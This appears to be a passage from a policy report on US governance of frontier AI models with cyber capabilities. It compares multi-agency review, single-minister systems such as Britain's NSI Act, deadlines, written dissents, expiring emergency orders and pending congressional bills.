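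Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a restriction on American companies can keep a capability scarce. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese models and found their hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

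Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. By any of these estimates, if a standard took more than a year to write, open models would catch up with the systems that prompted it before it was finished.

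American reviewers have little power over open-weight models released abroad. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. CAISI could warn people about what the model could do, but no agency could withdraw the weights.

### Who uses the time?

A delay is useful only if it holds back attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with two acquisition rates, one for sophisticated attackers and one for the many organisations that defend themselves. Attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities by training on its answers or use a foreign substitute, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software has fewer options.

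In Commey's baseline, attackers need 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute and defenders need 1.43, so withholding the model would give attackers a lead of about four and a half months. These figures are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that immediate release is best. Withholding still stops casual criminals who cannot find a substitute, and a released model cannot be recalled. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

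Giving selected defenders the model early is one way to avoid this problem. It works only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey treats the time each takes as random with a constant rate. If defenders install at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the early-access window lasts τ, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

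If defenders need an average of 30 days to install their protection and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a 30-day window succeeds 61% of the time and a 90-day window 89%. Most failures of the 30-day window occur because defenders are not finished when the model becomes public, while most failures of the 90-day window occur because attackers find a substitute first.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. It also favours early access for the defender across the range of costs it examines. But defenders can lose their head start if their fixes reach users slowly. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

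Under the White House order of June, the government's 30-day review comes before the head start that lets defenders, such as banks and utilities, prepare for a model. If the agencies spend those 30 days arguing about whether the model is covered, the defenders have to wait too.

### What makes each failure worse?

Weak compromises are most dangerous when officials cannot correct them later. If the agencies approve a closed model with modest safeguards, they can ask the developer to strengthen those safeguards after an attack. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor those users or withdraw their access. A condition that all the agencies accepted as a compromise may then give no protection against a determined attacker.

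Rival releases also push agencies towards weak compromises. A long delay is harder to justify when a competitor offers something similar. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Officials might respond with a short delay that satisfies neither those who fear the model nor those who think the restriction is pointless.

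But a rival's model is not always an immediate substitute. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing its weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI listed it as an open-weight model. If an American agency had dropped a restriction in August on the grounds that attackers could download GLM-5.3 instead, it would have acted too early.

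Secret evidence makes a pretext harder to detect, especially if only one agency can see the evidence. To question the NSA director's decision about which models are covered, other agencies need the classified test results and someone who understands them. Otherwise, they can only trust the NSA or object without evidence.

A security claim against a company in a political dispute is more likely to be a pretext, even before any other evidence is considered. In the earlier example, where one claim in five was pretextual, a late analysis raised the chance of pretext from 20% to 40%. If half of the security claims against companies in such disputes were pretextual, a late analysis would raise the chance to 73%. Other companies may end up in Anthropic's position. Chatham House reports that a directive of June 5 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses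 their technology. A company that keeps such limits could therefore enter a review already in conflict with some of its reviewers.

Responsibility becomes more diffuse when few people can judge the evidence. If Treasury, Homeland Security and the White House all rely on CAISI's small team of testers, their three approvals reflect only one technical opinion, but each can later say that the others agreed. Axios' sources said the private framework gives the review to various officials instead of a single office, which makes diffuse responsibility more likely.

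Irreversible harm and secrecy make it harder to assign blame. After an attack with an open model, investigators may not be able to tell who ran the model, or whether restricting an American model would have made any difference. If the test results are classified, Congress may struggle to find out which official ignored a warning.

### Is slowness a useful brake?

One defence of slow review is that it gives people time to prepare for a capability before it spreads. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. This defence is strongest for decisions to release model weights or export chips, because a government cannot recall a downloaded model and would struggle to recover thousands of chips from abroad. A few extra months also give agencies a chance to discover that a buyer is a front for someone else.

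The Bureau of Industry and Security presents its own strictness as an improvement. In its annual report, it accuses the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications and granting more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, the Bureau granted 16 such licences. But a deliberate refusal is different from a delay, because a refused company can appeal or find another customer, while one that hears nothing can do neither with confidence.

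Slow review prevents action only when action requires a decision. It doesn't stop a model's release under a voluntary scheme, and it slows defenders as well as attackers. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

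The opposing view is that when a danger seems urgent and a committee needs weeks, officials who can act alone will be tempted to do so, as Commerce did over Fable 5. Exporters also lose faith in a procedure that misses its own deadlines. In the US-China Business Council survey, only 30% of respondents thought the Bureau followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

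It is harder to prove that slowness causes officials to bypass review. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, the government had not finished its framework for reviewing models, so there was no slow joint procedure to avoid. Warren also complains in the letter that the Bureau gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, licence-free access to advanced chips, which removed the need for case-by-case review. Warren suspects favouritism, pointing to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures, while the Bureau describes its agreement with the Emirates as a partnership with strong security conditions. Neither explanation depends on delays in the licensing queue.

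A thorough review can catch fewer dangerous models than a quicker, less thorough one if officials often bypass it. Suppose a slow review would catch 60% of the dangerous models it examines, but officials bypass it 40% of the time. It would catch 36% of dangerous models overall. A quicker review that would catch only 45% of those it examines, but that officials bypass 5% of the time, would catch about 43% overall.

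## Which decision rules reduce these failures, and do single-agency systems do better?

Letting one person decide should make a review quicker and give officials less reason to bypass it. Britain does this for takeovers under its National Security and Investment Act 2021. A unit in the Cabinet Office collects advice from other departments, and one minister then decides. No other department has a vote, so they cannot formally deadlock.

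### One minister decides

Buyers must notify the government before they acquire certain companies in sensitive sectors such as defence. If they complete such a deal without approval, it is legally void. The minister can "call in" a deal for a full review and then issue a "final order" that imposes conditions on the deal, bans it or unwinds it.

The table compares the last two reporting years, which end in March. Its figures come from three law firms' summaries of the government's annual report: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*.

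| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Cleared after a call-in | 35 | 44 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Withdrawn after a call-in | 5 | 4 |

Eight of the nine final orders in 2025–26 let the deal go ahead with conditions, according to Katten, and the ninth prohibited it.

A single decision-maker does not seem to decide difficult cases much faster. A minister who decides alone still has to wait for other departments' advice. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the British government took 11 working days on average just to accept a filing as complete. The government then has 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in. Paul Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* puts complex cases at three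 and a half to four months from filing to decision, although the 110 working days it also mentions would be closer to five. The full CFIUS timetable is 105 days, or about three and a half months. Both systems can run longer, since British officials pause the clock when they ask for information and companies refile with CFIUS.

The two countries' intervention rates are not directly comparable. About six in seven British notifications are compulsory, and the Act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones, so the British total includes many harmless deals. CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers, most of whom file voluntarily. Its count of 207 notices in 2025 includes refiled deals twice and excludes the short declarations that companies often use for simple cases.

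Whether Britain looks stricter than the United States depends heavily on which cases are counted. CFIUS imposed conditions on, or the president banned, about 11% of the deals that finished the process in 2025. British ministers issued final orders in 0.7% of the notified deals they reviewed, which looks far more lenient, but in 16% of the cases that finished after a call-in, which looks slightly stricter. Neither comparison shows whether one minister makes fewer mistakes than nine agencies.

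The British system makes clear who is responsible but reveals little about the reasons. The government must publish a notice of each final order, but it has no legal duty to publish anything about a deal before that, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). It therefore did not have to explain the 44 clearances and four withdrawals in 2025–26. Final orders fell by almost half that year while notifications rose. Buyers may have posed fewer risks, or ministers may have become keener on investment, but outsiders cannot tell which.

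One minister also has plenty of room for political judgement. In 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took over a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, and ministers did not stop it. In November 2022, after the Act had taken effect and the prime minister had changed twice, a new business secretary ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. Nexperia complained that the government had ignored the remedies the company offered, much as Nippon Steel later complained about CFIUS. Ministers may have had good security reasons for changing course, but the public notice was too brief for anyone to check.

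In Britain, companies can challenge the minister's decision itself in court, whereas American law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. The right to challenge may not help companies much. LetterOne, an investment company founded by Russian businessmen, challenged an order to sell a British broadband firm, but the High Court gave ministers wide latitude on security and ruled against it in 2024.

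### Britain's AI testers

Britain also keeps its AI testing in one civilian ministry. The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but has close ties to the intelligence services. Transformer reports the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former GCHQ chief AI officer as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute can therefore draw on the intelligence services' expertise and reach the prime minister without going through an interdepartmental committee.

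The institute has no regulatory powers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw, so it depends on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to cooperate, because they get expert testing and can publish the flaws it finds. A company that expected a damaging result might refuse, and Britain would then have to find some other legal power or let the release go ahead.

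Neither CAISI nor the British institute has legal powers, so the law can't explain why CAISI appears to have much less influence in its own government. The British institute has more money, more staff and easier access to senior officials. Its political position may also be easier, since most of the leading companies it tests are American and have less influence over British ministers than over the White House.

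### A deadline with a stated default

Deadlines prevent deadlock and quiet stalling best when the rules also specify what happens if agencies miss them. In export licensing, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security can treat 30 days of silence from a department reviewing an application as consent.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar proposal for AI. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before its release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute points out that the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations in the time developers submitted fifteen models, five would be released without a completed test, and a developer with something to hide might submit its model during a busy period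 to avoid one.

Blocking every model whose review misses the deadline would penalize developers for the government's staff shortage. A middle course would let a developer give the model to approved partners at the deadline but keep it from the public for a further fixed period. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 worked roughly like this. Security agencies that stalled would lose their ability to hold back the model, and the developer would still have a reason to answer their questions. The rule would also need to limit pauses in the review, or officials could avoid the deadline by asking for more information.

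### Votes and written dissents

Majority voting stops one agency from holding out until the others accept its terms. The committee that adds companies to the Entity List already works this way. A body with an even number of votes needs a tie-break, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2–2 split over Tarapur showed.

The bigger drawback, as in the earlier five-agency example, is that a majority can outvote the only agency that understands the danger. A written dissent would not stop a model's release, but the people voting would see the warning and find it harder to claim later that nobody had told them. The law required the nuclear commissioners to publish their dissents. An AI review body could send classified dissents to congressional committees.

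Cautious officials might write a dissent in every doubtful case to protect themselves. If an agency dissented from a random 60% of approvals and two approvals later went wrong, there would be an 84% chance that it had dissented from at least one of them, and it would look wise by chance. Investigators should therefore check how often an agency dissents before giving it credit. Requiring each dissent to name the specific danger and the measure that would reduce it would also discourage empty dissents.

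### Advice without a vote

An agency that supplies an assessment but has no vote cannot use a security claim to block a decision. The Director of National Intelligence has this role in CFIUS, and the safety board for nuclear space launches has a similar one. The arrangement also helps expose pretexts, because a voting member who alleges a threat missing from the intelligence assessment must explain where the claim came from.

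Decision-makers can also give the advice little weight, as they reportedly did with CAISI's tests of Fable 5. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office (House Science Committee, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, 2026). These provisions would have made it harder to shut CAISI out of the May 2026 meetings, but officials would still not have to respond to its findings. Requiring the decision-maker to answer the assessment in writing would add perhaps a day.

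The separation between advice and decision is easy to lose. If Jay Clayton's AI task force began to decide individual cases, the intelligence director would oversee the intelligence and also help choose the policy that intelligence was supposed to inform.

### A named signature

When many agencies contribute to a decision, requiring one senior official to sign it makes clear who must answer for the result. In Britain a minister has this role, and Congress added a similar requirement to CFIUS in 2007. The US president must personally authorise only the riskiest space launches carrying nuclear systems.

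The official needs time to read each file. No minister could study 1,324 notifications a year, but 60 called-in cases come to little more than one a week. The workload for frontier AI would also be manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and if each released a model about every 45 days, the official would make about 40 decisions a year.

Requiring a signature can also make officials too cautious. If they have to sign approvals but not delays, they can avoid blame by leaving a model in review. Heifetz and Grotto's certification proposal for CFIUS has the opposite bias, toward approval. A fairer rule would require a signature for both approvals and delays, including informal requests to hold a model back. Under that rule, someone in the White House would have had to sign the request to limit GPT-5.6, which would have made it much harder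 to say afterwards that OpenAI had needed no permission.

### Emergency orders that expire

Some decisions are too urgent for any of these procedures. For these, one agency could act immediately under an order that would expire after about a week unless other agencies confirmed it. Under a comparable rule in American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without waiting for a judge, but the surveillance must stop within seven days unless a special court approves it.

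This rule lets officials respond to a danger within hours and limits how long a restriction imposed by mistake or on a pretext can last. If the other agencies deadlock, the restriction ends. How well the rule works depends heavily on how many of them must agree. Suppose three agencies review each order, and each independently has an 80% chance of confirming a justified order in time and a 20% chance of confirming an unjustified one. If two must agree, about 90% of justified orders and 10% of unjustified ones stay in force. If only one must agree, more than 99% of justified orders stay in force, but so do 49% of unjustified ones.

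These figures would be too optimistic if the agencies just followed the president, as they did when Trump ordered them to stop using Claude. A court or an independent commission would be a stronger check, though it might take longer to understand the evidence.

Two House bills would create emergency powers over AI, but neither requires other agencies to confirm an order. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would hold the emergency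 powers and consult Commerce and the intelligence director, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would still improve on the letter that Commerce sent Anthropic. Commerce would have to state the basis for each order and what would end it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The developer could ask for a hearing at which Commerce would have to justify the order. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

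But courts generally could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so under this bill Commerce could have imposed and lifted a similar one without having to defend it in court. The bill does set a high threshold for acting, since it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The minor flaws that Anthropic saw in the government's demonstration would probably not have met that threshold.

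The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might get around that limit by citing a smaller risk and using its export powers again.

### Who should test the models?

White House officials have been gaining authority over CAISI without any change in the law. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. After Trump ordered the executive branch to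 replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that the centre was still not publishing its research and had only an acting director, who also ran its parent institute. Some observers thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry. The arrangement also blurs responsibility, because if the centre missed a danger, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and the acting director could each blame the others.

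One alternative is to house the tests in the NSA, which can handle classified evidence and has many more cyber specialists than CAISI. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations. The NSA's director already decides which models are covered, so the same agency would then produce the evidence and make that decision. That would speed up the review but leave fewer people able to challenge a mistake.

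OpenAI and others in the industry want a civilian agency to do the testing. Companies prefer a tester that is less secretive and cannot easily restrict them, but the public also has a reason to worry about the NSA, because its director also commands the military's cyber forces. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to people who attack foreign networks, and they may want to keep some of those flaws secret while defenders need to fix them.

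The Energy Department has a stronger case for running tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. Horizon notes that its three weapons laboratories have classified facilities and deep expertise in these fields, and that the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. They also run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In 2025 Kratsios named the department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible places for this kind of evaluation.

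Unlike Commerce, the Energy Department has no duty to promote business. But it is using AI for its flagship science programme and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it may not want to offend them. Its record of managing the nuclear weapons programme also counts against giving it an urgent new task.

CAISI could keep its agreements with the companies and pay the laboratories to run the tests that need weapons scientists or secret data. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House to strengthen testing at both CAISI and the laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The official in charge could still make the decision alone, after reading both reports if a laboratory disagreed with CAISI about a model.

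### What Congress is considering

Most of the proposals in Congress would keep AI oversight in Commerce.

| Bill | Main change | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Writes CAISI into law, within its present institute | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Moves CAISI out of that institute but keeps it in Commerce | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
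| FRONTIER Act | Creates an under secretary for AI security and emergency orders | Referred to committees, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems | Introduced in July 2026 |

As of December 2026, all of these bills had little time left to pass. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

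The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced furthest, perhaps because it changes the least. It would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to vote the money separately. The bill would give CAISI no power to regulate, and its provisions would expire after five years. The version offered in committee also lets the commerce secretary decide whether to carry out the study on moving CAISI.

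The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported, and CAISI would license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept, which Transformer reported left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, tried to pass parts of it separately.

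The FRONTIER Act adopts the draft's plan for licensed auditors but has the new under secretary license them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary, and the bill doesn't mention Senate approval, so the commerce secretary would control both the main source of advice and the emergency decision. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee consider the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after July.

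LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that senators were also working on a bipartisan safety bill in September.

One clause in the AI Security and Innovation Act could make CAISI's tests less useful in an emergency. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gave CAISI when they regulate the company's related activities. Companies would have less to fear from being candid, so CAISI might learn about more dangers. But if a company told CAISI that its model could help someone attack a power grid, Commerce might have to find the same evidence elsewhere before it could restrict the model.
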